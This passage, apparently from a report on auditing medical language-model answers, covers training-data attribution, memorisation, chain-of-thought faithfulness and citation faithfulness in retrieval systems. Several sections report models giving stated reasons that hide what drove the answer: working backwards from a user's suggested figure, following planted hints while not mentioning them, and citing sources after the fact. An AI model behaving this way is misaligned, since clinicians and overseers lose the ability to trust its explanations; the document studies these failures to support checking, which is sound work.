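The screen therefore flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. This didn't hurt its reported precision much because 71% of the test passages were harmful. Harmful passages should be far rarer in ordinary use. If one answer in 100 were harmful and the screen's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 60 false alarms for every harmful answer it caught, and doctors would soon start ignoring it.

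Many of the false alarms could come from gaps in the graph, which had about 22,000 concepts and 416,000 relations. A graph built from the UMLS, a large American collection of medical vocabularies, contained only about 11% of the true relations the researchers needed. With that graph, the screen caught slightly more harmful passages, but its accuracy fell to 69.9%.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a newer graph-based method called FAITH. FAITH's scores agree with clinicians' judgments better than those of other automatic methods, and it can identify which claim looks wrong. But its reliability also depends heavily on how complete and accurate the graph is.

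Checking doses would require a much more detailed graph. The relations that Alber and colleagues describe record whether one thing treats, causes, diagnoses or rules out another. A dosing rule such as the one for metformin also needs a kidney function range, a daily maximum and a country. Without those entries, the screen cannot distinguish 1000 mg from 2000 mg.

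## Tracing an answer to training text or to the model's own explanation

If a model answers "1000 mg" from its weights and no database has an entry to compare, a pharmacist may want to know where the number came from. Because the model retrieved no document, the pharmacist can only search the training text or ask the model to explain its answer.

### Estimating the effect of one page

Ideally, a researcher would delete a page from the training text, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. That is far too expensive to repeat for every page. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result from the trained model:

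influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ t

The training gradient t lists how the model's error on the page would change if each weight increased slightly. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text. The query gradient q is the same list for the answer. The Hessian H describes how sharply the error on the whole training text rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse increases the influence of a page that affects weights the other pages barely constrain. A positive influence means that counting the page more heavily in training would make the answer more probable. If there are n pages in total, deleting this one changes the logarithm of the answer's probability by about −influence/n.

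Suppose a model has a single weight, which sets the odds of answering "1000 mg" instead of "2000 mg" for our patient. It is trained on 1,000 web pages, of which 900 give the dose as 1000 mg and 100 as 2000 mg, so it learns to answer "1000 mg" with 90% probability. H is then 0.09, and the gradient is −0.1 for any text that gives the dose as 1000 mg and 0.9 for any that gives it as 2000 mg.

| Page says | Influence on the answer "1000 mg" | Probability of that answer without the page |
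|---|---|---|
| 1000 mg | (−0.1 × −0.1) / 0.09 = 0.11 | 89.99% |
| 2000 mg | (−0.1 × 0.9) / 0.09 = −1 | 90.09% |

All 900 correct pages get the same small score, so no single page can usefully be called the source of the answer. The pages with the largest effect are the ones that contradict the answer. The formula is also accurate only for small changes. Adding up the scores of the correct pages predicts that deleting all 900 would leave the probability at 81%, but it would fall to zero.

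In a large model, an influential page may not mention metformin. If the model gets 1000 mg by halving a common dose for anyone with poor kidney function, it may have learned to do that from pages about other drugs, and those pages could score higher for influence than the official metformin entry.

Nobody can calculate the exact formula for a large model. H has a row and a column for every weight, which for 8 billion weights means 64 quintillion numbers, and every page needs its own gradient. The formula also assumes that the weights have settled, but training of large models stops before they do. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, and DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* lists several. GradDot leaves out H and multiplies the two gradients directly, while EKFAC replaces H with a simpler approximation for each layer. The list also includes BM25, an ordinary search formula that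 ranks texts by the words they share with the query, without using the model.

### Matching an answer word for word

*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a search tool for three of the open OLMo models. It finds passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the model's training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out the steps:

1. Split the answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each word, find the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text.
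3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The second step uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. The software can then look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary, searching 4 trillion tokens in about 42 comparisons. Tracing an answer of around 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

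The matches are based on wording, so a single fact can be split between two of them. In an example about the singer Celine Dion, one match ends with "she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". The two could come from different pages, and neither contains the whole fact that she won Eurovision in 1988.

Suppose OLMo writes about metformin, "In moderate kidney disease, the maximum daily dose is 1000 mg." The second half of that sentence could match a page about a different drug. If the whole sentence matches, it may match thousands of pages, and deleting any one of them from the training data would probably not change the answer. The UK product information gives the rule in a table, so it might not match even if the model learned the rule from it.

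The most important part of a medical answer is also the hardest to match to training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by a 32-billion-weight OLMo model and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. The decision's share is small partly because decisions are so short, and doses in medical answers are also short.

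Small changes of wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method that compares overall overlap did, because every new name broke up a match. Writing "Glucophage" instead of "metformin" could have the same effect.

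### Retrieving text that resembles the answer

Steerling-8B, the model with named concepts, has a third way to search its training text. Madsen and colleagues divided that text into about 11 billion chunks and used a separate model to turn each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. To trace a passage of an answer, they average Steerling-8B's activations over the passage, use a small network to convert the average into another list of 1,024 numbers, and retrieve the chunks whose lists are most similar to it.

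They say clearly that this is a substitute for influence and not a causal account. To test the search, they took 1,000 chunks from the index and searched for each one. The chunk itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, so the search works well even though they had compressed the index by a factor of 64. But the test doesn't measure whether the retrieved text affected an answer.

In an earlier announcement, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs promised to trace an output to the training documents that "shaped it". The later summary by Madsen and colleagues mentions only the training data that the output most resembles. The announcement's own examples fit this weaker claim better. For a sentence about proving by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational, the retrieved text includes a page about disproving statements with counterexamples, which is a different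 technique.

Similarity would be a poor guide to a dose, since two chunks that are identical except that one says 1000 mg and the other 2000 mg would probably both rank near the top. Outsiders can't easily check this because the public version of Steerling-8B doesn't directly support the search. Guide Labs asks anyone who wants the search feature to get in touch.

### Passages that medical models repeat

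An answer's source is better evidenced when the model reproduces its training text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, studied versions of Llama with extra training on medical text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a document from that text and checked whether its continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

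| Medical model | Documents | Original Llama model | Medical model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | Clinical guidelines | 5.77% | 11.33% |
| Meditron-7B | Research abstracts | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Meditron-7B | Full research articles | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| Me-LLaMA-13B | Hospital notes | 0.10% | 15.32% |

Comparison with the original model provides stronger evidence than a text match. Meditron-7B differs from its baseline only in the extra training, so that training must have caused most of the increase on guidelines. The Me-LLaMA row is less certain because its baseline was a smaller model. The comparison doesn't show which guideline led to which answer.

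Li and colleagues call memorisation beneficial when a model recalls medical knowledge, uninformative when it repeats boilerplate, and harmful when it reveals private data or reproduces exam material. They reviewed 800 passages of 50 tokens that Meditron-7B had repeated exactly. Of these, 244 were disclaimers, permissions and editorial notices, another 118 contained information about drugs, and 39 contained guidance on patient care. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 patient records from Yale's hospitals, and it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, mostly dates, ages and names.

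Text that closely matches the original can still get the facts wrong. Meditron's version of a psychology abstract scored 0.87 on the study's measure of similarity in meaning. The original reports that self-esteem affected the link between insecure attachment and anxiety, but Meditron's version describes a link with something other than anxiety.

A model may also answer an exam question correctly because it saw that question in training. After fine-tuning on MedQA, a popular set of licensing-exam questions, Med-LLaMA3 could reproduce 15% of the answer options that the researchers had removed, compared with about 6% for the ordinary Llama 3.

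Memorised text often survives later training. Li and colleagues collected the guideline passages that Meditron-7B repeated before or after fine-tuning on exam questions, and found that it repeated 72% of them both times. With prompts of 500 tokens instead of 50, the share rose to 87%. An outdated guideline could stay in a model through several rounds of further training. But doctors don't usually start a question with the opening lines of a guideline. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could also recite biographies while failing to answer questions about them.

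### Medical claims in open training text

Researchers can also count how often a term or claim appears in the training text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) did this for medical abbreviations and for 12 disputed claims, such as that vaccines are linked to autism. For each abbreviation, the researchers searched for documents containing it and had GPT-4o check whether a sample of up to 500 used it in the medical sense.

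Common hospital shorthand can be almost absent from training text. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in a collection of American discharge notes but in only about 12 documents of Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. "HKS", for the heel-knee-shin test, appears in one Dolma document. Models tended to do better on abbreviations that appeared more often in the corpora. For disputed claims, a "non-negligible portion" of documents supported the falsehood, and models sometimes repeated it.

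These are correlations between a whole corpus and a model's behaviour, so they can explain why a kind of error is likely but can't trace a particular answer to its source. Nobody seems to have published a similar search for retracted papers, which would be easy to look for because each has a title and a date after which nobody should rely on it. The closest work on outdated advice is Vladika and colleagues' count of Cochrane reviews.

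All these methods need the training text or an index of it, which outsiders lack for closed models and for most open-weight ones, including Llama 3. In their test, Jia and colleagues could search the training text of a small OLMo model, which interpreted only 54% of the abbreviations correctly, but not that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which interpreted 96% correctly. Even public text can become unsearchable, as happened when the index for RedPajama, one of their three corpora, went offline during the study.

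### Why a stated reason can differ from the cause

Anyone can ask a closed model for its reasons. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting the next token. Its training text is full of plausible medical explanations, so the model can write one regardless of what determined its answer.

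According to *Thought Branches* (2025), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint about the right option can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question even when its chain of thought never mentions the hint.

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, the method that revealed Claude's unstated diagnosis of pre-eclampsia, to compare the arithmetic Claude wrote down with the calculation inside the model. For a problem that needed an easy square root, the written steps matched those in the graph. They then asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to find a cosine that would fit.

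The same thing could happen if a nurse writes, "I make it 2000 mg, can you check?" The model might produce a neat calculation that ends in 2000, and the nurse would take it as an independent check.

Probes suggest that models often produce reasoning to fit an answer already selected. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that in models trained to follow instructions, the answer is often determined before any reasoning is written. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) could predict from the activations, before the first word of reasoning, whether a model was about to rationalise a hinted answer.

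### Deleting the reasons a model gives

*Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) found very few studies of how models reach their answers in medicine. Several have appeared since, and two of them delete the information a model cites and check whether its answer changes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. Blanking out one quotation at a time changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), deleting the clinical concepts that six models had cited on 150 questions changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

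These results are less damaging than they sound, because an exam case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who relied on the fever might still reach the diagnosis without it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound. They also say that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, which seems inconsistent with the 1 to 5 point drop in accuracy they report. For ChatGPT, the rate of improvement is a share of the 8 questions it first got wrong, while the rate of harm is a share of the 92 it got right.

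Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones, and they suggest that correct answers often come from shortcuts. Random variation may explain much of this difference. Models tend to be less sure of the questions they get wrong, so those answers are more likely to change whatever the researcher deletes. Deletions also changed more answers on questions where a model was already inconsistent from one run to the next, which fits this explanation. They also count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a genuine cause of an answer in their worked example, although it was the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the printed case summary. Unless it appeared in the full question, they couldn't have deleted it.

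*Walk the Talk?* (2025) handled the randomness better by collecting 50 responses per question. It measured how much each concept in a MedQA question affected the model's answers and how much the model's explanations implied it did, then scored how well the two agreed, with 1 as the maximum. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, though the 90% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.77. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower.

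### Planting a reason

Planting a false reason is a cleaner test, because the researcher knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues gave each question an extra line that named a wrong option as correct. The three models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still followed it 80% of the time.

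Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a much larger test with 8,627 questions. They added a sentence that either gave fabricated evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that it was correct. They then used 1,153 of the questions to check whether the models disclosed this.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Final response didn't mention the assertion |
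|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 87% |

The bare assertion swayed the models more than the evidence did, and they disclosed it less often. GPT-5.4's answers barely changed when the assertion was attributed to the patient but shifted by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority. A senior doctor's mistake in the notes could therefore be especially hard to catch.

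The chain of thought was more informative than the final response, and mentioned the planted sentence 81% to 98% of the time. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another AI model look for corrupted decisions. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them by reading an open model's chain of thought, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% from final responses alone. The companies behind the leading closed models withhold the full chain of thought, so a hospital can't check those models this way.

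Even a chain of thought that never mentions the planted sentence may depend on it. The researchers took 40 such cases from the DeepSeek model, cut the reasoning off at various points, and had the model continue with the planted sentence removed from the question. When that sentence had contained fabricated evidence, the wrong answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through the reasoning. When it had been a bare assertion, this happened nearly three quarters of the way through.

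*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to tests of this kind. It argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove an explanation false, because a network does many things in parallel and any readable explanation has to leave most of them out. That is a fair point about models in general, but a doctor asking for a second opinion needs to know if the model is only repeating the first one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends keeping chains of thought for communication but checking them by other means, such as activation patching, before relying on them as explanations.

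### What a pharmacist could establish about one answer

If the 1000 mg answer came from OLMo, a text match could prove that a particular page was in the training text. That would be useful if the page were a withdrawn label, but it wouldn't show that the answer depended on the page. An influence score could estimate whether the page made the answer more likely, subject to the approximations above. A similarity search would only find related text. If the model reproduced a whole guideline paragraph verbatim, the pharmacist could be fairly confident that the wording was in the training text, though it might have come from any one of many copies.

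With a closed model, the pharmacist has only the explanation, but it is still useful because the pharmacist can check its claims. If the explanation is that the limit is 1000 mg because the eGFR is below 45, the pharmacist can look up that cut-off in the product information. They can also change the eGFR to 50 and ask again in a few new chats. Under the UK rule, the limit should rise to 2000 mg. If the answer stays at 1000 mg, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it rises to 2000 mg, the answer probably depends on the eGFR, but the pharmacist still won't know where the model learned the rule.

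## Audits of answers that cite retrieved sources

Tracing a model's metformin rule back to its training text is difficult, but a hospital can avoid the problem by giving the model a document to answer from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers, usually with citations, so a pharmacist who reads "1000 mg a day [1]" can open source 1.

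### From a guideline to a cited answer

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a fairly typical system for questions about prostate and breast cancer:

1. Software converts the guidelines to plain text and splits them into chunks of 512 tokens. Neighbouring chunks share 100 tokens, so a sentence at a boundary usually stays whole in one of them.
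2. A small language model trained on medical abstracts turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a question comes in, the same small model turns it into an embedding too.
4. The database ranks the chunks by how closely their embeddings match the question's and returns the top seven.
5. The main model, GPT-4o, receives the question and the seven chunks in one prompt and writes an answer.

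In many systems, the main model also writes citation markers such as [1] as it goes. The ranking uses cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding, d is a chunk's embedding, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. A similarity of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Weights affect nearly every step after the text is split. The small model's own weights determine which texts count as similar. A chunk about metformin at an eGFR of 30 to 44 and one about an eGFR of 45 to 59 would probably have almost the same embedding, so the wrong one could rank first. Some systems also have the main model rewrite the question before the search, which brings in its parametric knowledge even earlier. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.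 The model's first guess was parvovirus, so the system searched for parvovirus, and the model never received the evidence for the right diagnosis.

The retrieved documents change the main model's activations as it writes, but it still predicts every token, including the citation markers, with the same weights. Instructing the model to use only the documents doesn't disable what it learned in training.

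Splitting a document into passages for retrieval can cause errors that do not originate in the model's weights. If a split falls inside the metformin table, the model may receive "30–44" and "1000 mg" without the heading that identifies 1000 mg as a daily maximum.

### The case for retrieval

Retrieval lets a hospital control the documents a model is given when it answers. If a regulator relaxes a dosing rule, as the FDA did for metformin in 2016, the hospital can replace one document without changing the model's weights. It can also date, correct or withdraw each document, and clinicians can read them. The collection can include material that was not in any model's training data, such as the hospital's own protocols.

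Retrieval can greatly increase the share of correct answers. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) asked models 130 neurology questions four times each and compared the answers with American guidelines. Without retrieval, 60% of GPT-4o's answers were correct, 12% were wrong, and the rest were classed as inaccurate. With retrieved documents, 87% were correct and 4% were wrong. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and probably have less to gain from retrieval on questions like these.

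Retrieval makes answers easier to check. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a system with retrieval cited the relevant guideline in 89.3% of its answers, often with the chapter and recommendation number. Models without retrieval cited it in 6.0% to 25.3% of theirs. But human raters found hallucinations in 7.3% of the retrieval system's answers, compared with 1.3% for Mistral Small 3.2, a model that rarely cited anything. The paper suggests that the retrieval system sometimes misread the guideline.

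### A fitting source for an answer from the weights

A citation can lack support, meaning the source doesn't say what the answer claims, or lack faithfulness, meaning the model didn't use the source to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

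Suppose a pharmacist asks about our patient with an eGFR of 38, and the system retrieves the UK product information. The model's weights already make "1000 mg a day" the likely answer, so it writes that, then adds the citation [1] because "1000 mg" appears in document 1. The pharmacist opens the document and finds the right dose, so the citation is fully supported. But the model would have written 1000 mg whatever the document said. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

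Citing a retrieved document that matches an answer drawn from the model's weights does no harm until the document changes. If the regulator cut a dose limit from 1000 mg to 500 mg and the hospital updated its copy, the model might go on writing 1000 mg and citing the new page. A pharmacist who had found the citation correct in ten checks before the change might not check again.

Some systems look for citations only after the model has finished its answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations are unfaithful by design, because sources found afterwards cannot have influenced the text.

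Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to the wrong source. They gave a question and five passages to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, and told it to use only those passages and end every sentence with one citation. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

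Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to a passage containing planted words for 145 of 1,123 statements (12.9%). On a fourth set, based on web pages, it did so for only 2.9%. The model never cited those passages for those statements without the planted words, so the planting must have caused the change.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's. The test would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. Developers who want faithful citations may have to reward them directly.

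Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, a much higher figure. They used a different model and, according to Khan and Bhuyan, counted only cases where the planted words reappeared in the new answer. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The planting test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a source, but a model could ignore the planted words and still have answered from its weights. Neither study used specifically medical questions.

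A hospital could test faithfulness more directly by changing the dose in a copy of the document from 1000 mg to 500 mg and giving the model that copy. If the model still answers 1000 mg and cites the copy, the dose came from somewhere else. If the answer changes to 500 mg, it depended on the document. That result is only partly reassuring, because the same model would also repeat a misprint.

### When documents and weights disagree

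A model's weights stay fixed after training while medicine changes, so conflicts with newer documents are unavoidable, as *Contradictions in Context* (2025) points out. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models tend to rely on their weights for well-known facts and on the documents when they are less confident. A model is therefore likely to be most confident and most outdated about a well-known rule that has recently changed, such as a dose limit for a common drug. Small changes in the order of the documents or the layout of the prompt can also change whether the model follows its weights or the documents.

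Zeng and colleagues' test of guideline revisions is probably the best medical evidence on this. Even the best model sometimes failed to apply the updated evidence fully. The prompts contained the correct evidence, which a real search may not find.

Models can also follow documents too readily. *CLEAR* (2026) cites HealthContradict, a medical benchmark in which models' answers changed substantially depending on whether the supplied evidence was correct, incorrect or contradictory. A single planted sentence misled the models in Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment. Always trusting the documents would fix the outdated answers but make the model easier to mislead.

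*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) warns that retrieved evidence can correct one answer and spoil another, a trade-off that average accuracy can hide. Suppose retrieval corrects the answers given to 8 of every 100 patients and spoils correct answers for 5 others. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but those 5 patients are worse off than without retrieval.

*CLEAR* suggests keeping the candidate answers separate at first. Its system produces one answer from the model's weights, one from a local document collection and one from a live search, then combines them. Having separate answers would let a hospital record when they disagree. For example, if the answer from the weights was 2000 mg and the answer from a local document was 1000 mg, the system could show both to a pharmacist.

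Outdated documents cause a separate problem. If a hospital adds the new metformin rule but forgets to remove the old one, the search may rank the old page first, because cosine similarity doesn't take a document's date into account. The system needs to store each document's date and status, and either use them in the ranking or exclude withdrawn pages.

### An audit of each step

Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed medical audit of retrieval so far. They used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and split expert answers into 1,924 statements that a good answer must include. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

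The search was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages for each question contained anything the answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none did. A similarity search can find many passages on the right subject that lack the fact needed to answer the question, and sometimes it gets the subject wrong too. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

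The models then chose poorly from what they received:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of those that reviewers couldn't verify | 13.3% | 77.2% |

The models invented references even with retrieval. The last row comes from a subset that the researchers checked by hand. If that subset is typical, about a quarter of Llama's references may not exist, compared with 1% or 2% of GPT-4o's.

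The 41% and 43% in the first row aren't rates of citation support, because the experts counted a passage as relevant if it contained one of the essential statements. An "irrelevant" passage could still support the sentence that cited it. For GPT-4o, 95.2% of the statements that cited irrelevant passages were factual, compared with 97.1% of those that cited relevant ones. Many of the correct statements with irrelevant citations may have come from the model's weights.

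With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were fully factual fell from 68% to 62%, a drop of 12 answers out of 200. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual, so this difference isn't very reliable. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and hadn't examined its safety.

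The pattern was clearer for omissions. When the search failed to find the evidence for an essential statement, Llama included that statement 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. The added documents apparently caused it to omit things it could otherwise state from its weights. A clinician wouldn't find these omissions by checking every citation, because omitted statements have no citations.

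Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, by 2.6 percentage points on five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on difficult cases published in the journal JAMA. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in the usual collections, so the documents add little and can interfere with their answers.

They then tried to fix the system by having the model reason about the case before searching and by training a filter to remove irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested did better with these changes than with ordinary retrieval. GPT-5.4 still scored about a point lower than it did without documents, though that difference could be due to chance. Even with the changes, 36.3% of the passages Llama cited on a sample of the JAMA cases were irrelevant.

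Retrieval may still be useful for strong models despite these results. The benchmarks mostly test established medicine and rarely include a guideline from last month or a hospital's own protocol, where retrieval should help most. The researchers recommend comparing each system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the test whenever the model, the search or the documents change.

### From supported statements to supported answers

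SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the audit found that working links did not guarantee support for a whole answer, even for models with retrieval. The audited models have since been superseded, but the distinction between support for a single statement and support for a whole answer still matters.

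Suppose an answer makes ten statements, and each has a 90% chance of support from its source, independently of the others. The chance that all ten have support is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

so about two answers in three contain at least one unsupported statement. To get fully supported answers 90% of the time, the rate for each statement would have to be almost 99%.

Errors in real answers are probably not independent. If a bad search ruins every citation in one answer and none in the next nine, 90% of the answers could be fully supported. With the same proportion of supported statements, no answer would be fully supported if each had exactly one bad citation. An audit therefore needs to report both the percentage of statements that are supported and the percentage of answers that are fully supported.

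Bad references can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 78.3% of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references in 44 correct and 44 incorrect answers. They found fabricated or misrepresented references in 7 of the correct answers and 22 of the incorrect ones. They report an overall rate of 33%, but incorrect answers made up half of this sample and only about a fifth of all the answers. Weighting the two groups by their share of all the answers lowers the rate to about 23%.

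In the same data, 22% of all answers were wrong, compared with about 47% of those with bad references and about 14% of those with accurate ones. Checking references would clearly help a doctor judge an answer, though some answers with accurate references were still wrong.

### What "60 to 65% evidence support" measures

In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) found that source documents supported only 60% to 65% of the output of GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. Ashoo (2026) quotes this figure in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's commentary, when discussing answers whose citations are all correct.

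Liang and colleagues gave the models reports of 97 clinical trials of mental health programmes and asked them to judge each trial's risk of bias, including whether participants had been assigned to groups at random. The models explained their judgements but gave no citations. The researchers then searched each report for the five passages that best matched a model's explanation, and GPT-5 judged whether those passages supported it.

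GPT-5 checked each explanation against at most five passages of 1,400 characters, or roughly 1,000 words in total. Trial reports are usually several times longer, and if the relevant sentence was elsewhere in the report, the explanation counted as a hallucination. More explanations were supported as the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three to five, so some of the remaining "hallucinations" probably occurred because the search missed the relevant passage. A correct judgment that a report doesn't mention something may also be hard to support with a quotation.

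The result also depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 classified many more explanations as outside the scope of the passages than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 also judged its own explanations, although their support rate of 64% was only slightly higher than the other models' rates.

Even so, the study found that the models often agreed with human reviewers about the direction of a judgment even when the check found no support for the models' reasons. For the overall risk of bias, GPT-5 matched the reviewers every time on a simplified two-way scale, but the rate of support for its reasons was 37 percentage points lower. The abstract gives the models' accuracy on this scale as 90% to 98% across the kinds of bias, but the paper's results go as low as 78%.

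### Tests of products that people use

Public chatbots often give no sources unless a user asks. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions to each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in February 2026. They scored the answers from 0 to 4 for visible authorship, sources, dates and disclosures, and the averages ranged from 0 to 0.25. They had removed branding and interface details before scoring, which may also have removed some source links.

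Services that search the web aren't necessarily more accurate. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* compared 432 answers about heart failure with an American guideline and other evidence. Reviewers found hallucinations in 14.8% of the answers from Perplexity, which is built around web search, and in 5.6% of those from DeepSeek. The study did not check whether Perplexity's sources supported its answers.

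OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, did well in the small antibiotic study by Hambrick and colleagues. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) cites another evaluation, in which physicians rated OpenEvidence's primary care recommendations as clear, relevant and well supported by citations. Such ratings are weaker evidence than checking each claim against its source.

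Kim and colleagues note that evaluations of products that cite retrieved sources have often measured the accuracy or quality of the answers, or the kinds of references cited. They want evaluators to check whether the product finds the necessary evidence, selects it and includes it in the answer. Outsiders can check some of this by reading the cited pages, but they usually can't see which retrieved passages the model left out.

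### Checking one claim at a time

Vladika and colleagues extended their cancer system to check every claim in its answers. After GPT-4o answers a question, it splits the answer into "atomic" facts, typically seven, each small enough to check separately. The system searches the guidelines again for each fact, and GPT-4o marks the fact true or false and rewrites it if it is false. The system repeats this up to three times, and then GPT-4o revises the whole answer.

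Medical experts compared the answers before and after the check:

| Questions | False facts caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |

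The best evidence for the method comes from the real cases, where it improved 20 answers and made 3 worse. The researchers report that the check often caught wrong drug doses. But outside the questions used for tuning, it missed about half of the false facts.

The abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, but that figure comes from MedGemma 27B on the questions used for tuning. With GPT-4o, the system caught 25% to 50% of hallucinations on the three cancer sets. These percentages are rough because only one or two facts in a hundred were hallucinations.

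The fact check uses about ten times as many tokens as the first answer alone, which makes it slower and more expensive. On a benchmark of guideline adherence, it raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while a simpler method, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, raised it to 28.3. The two methods were about equal for recent Gemini models, and the fact check was much better for the smallest model tested.

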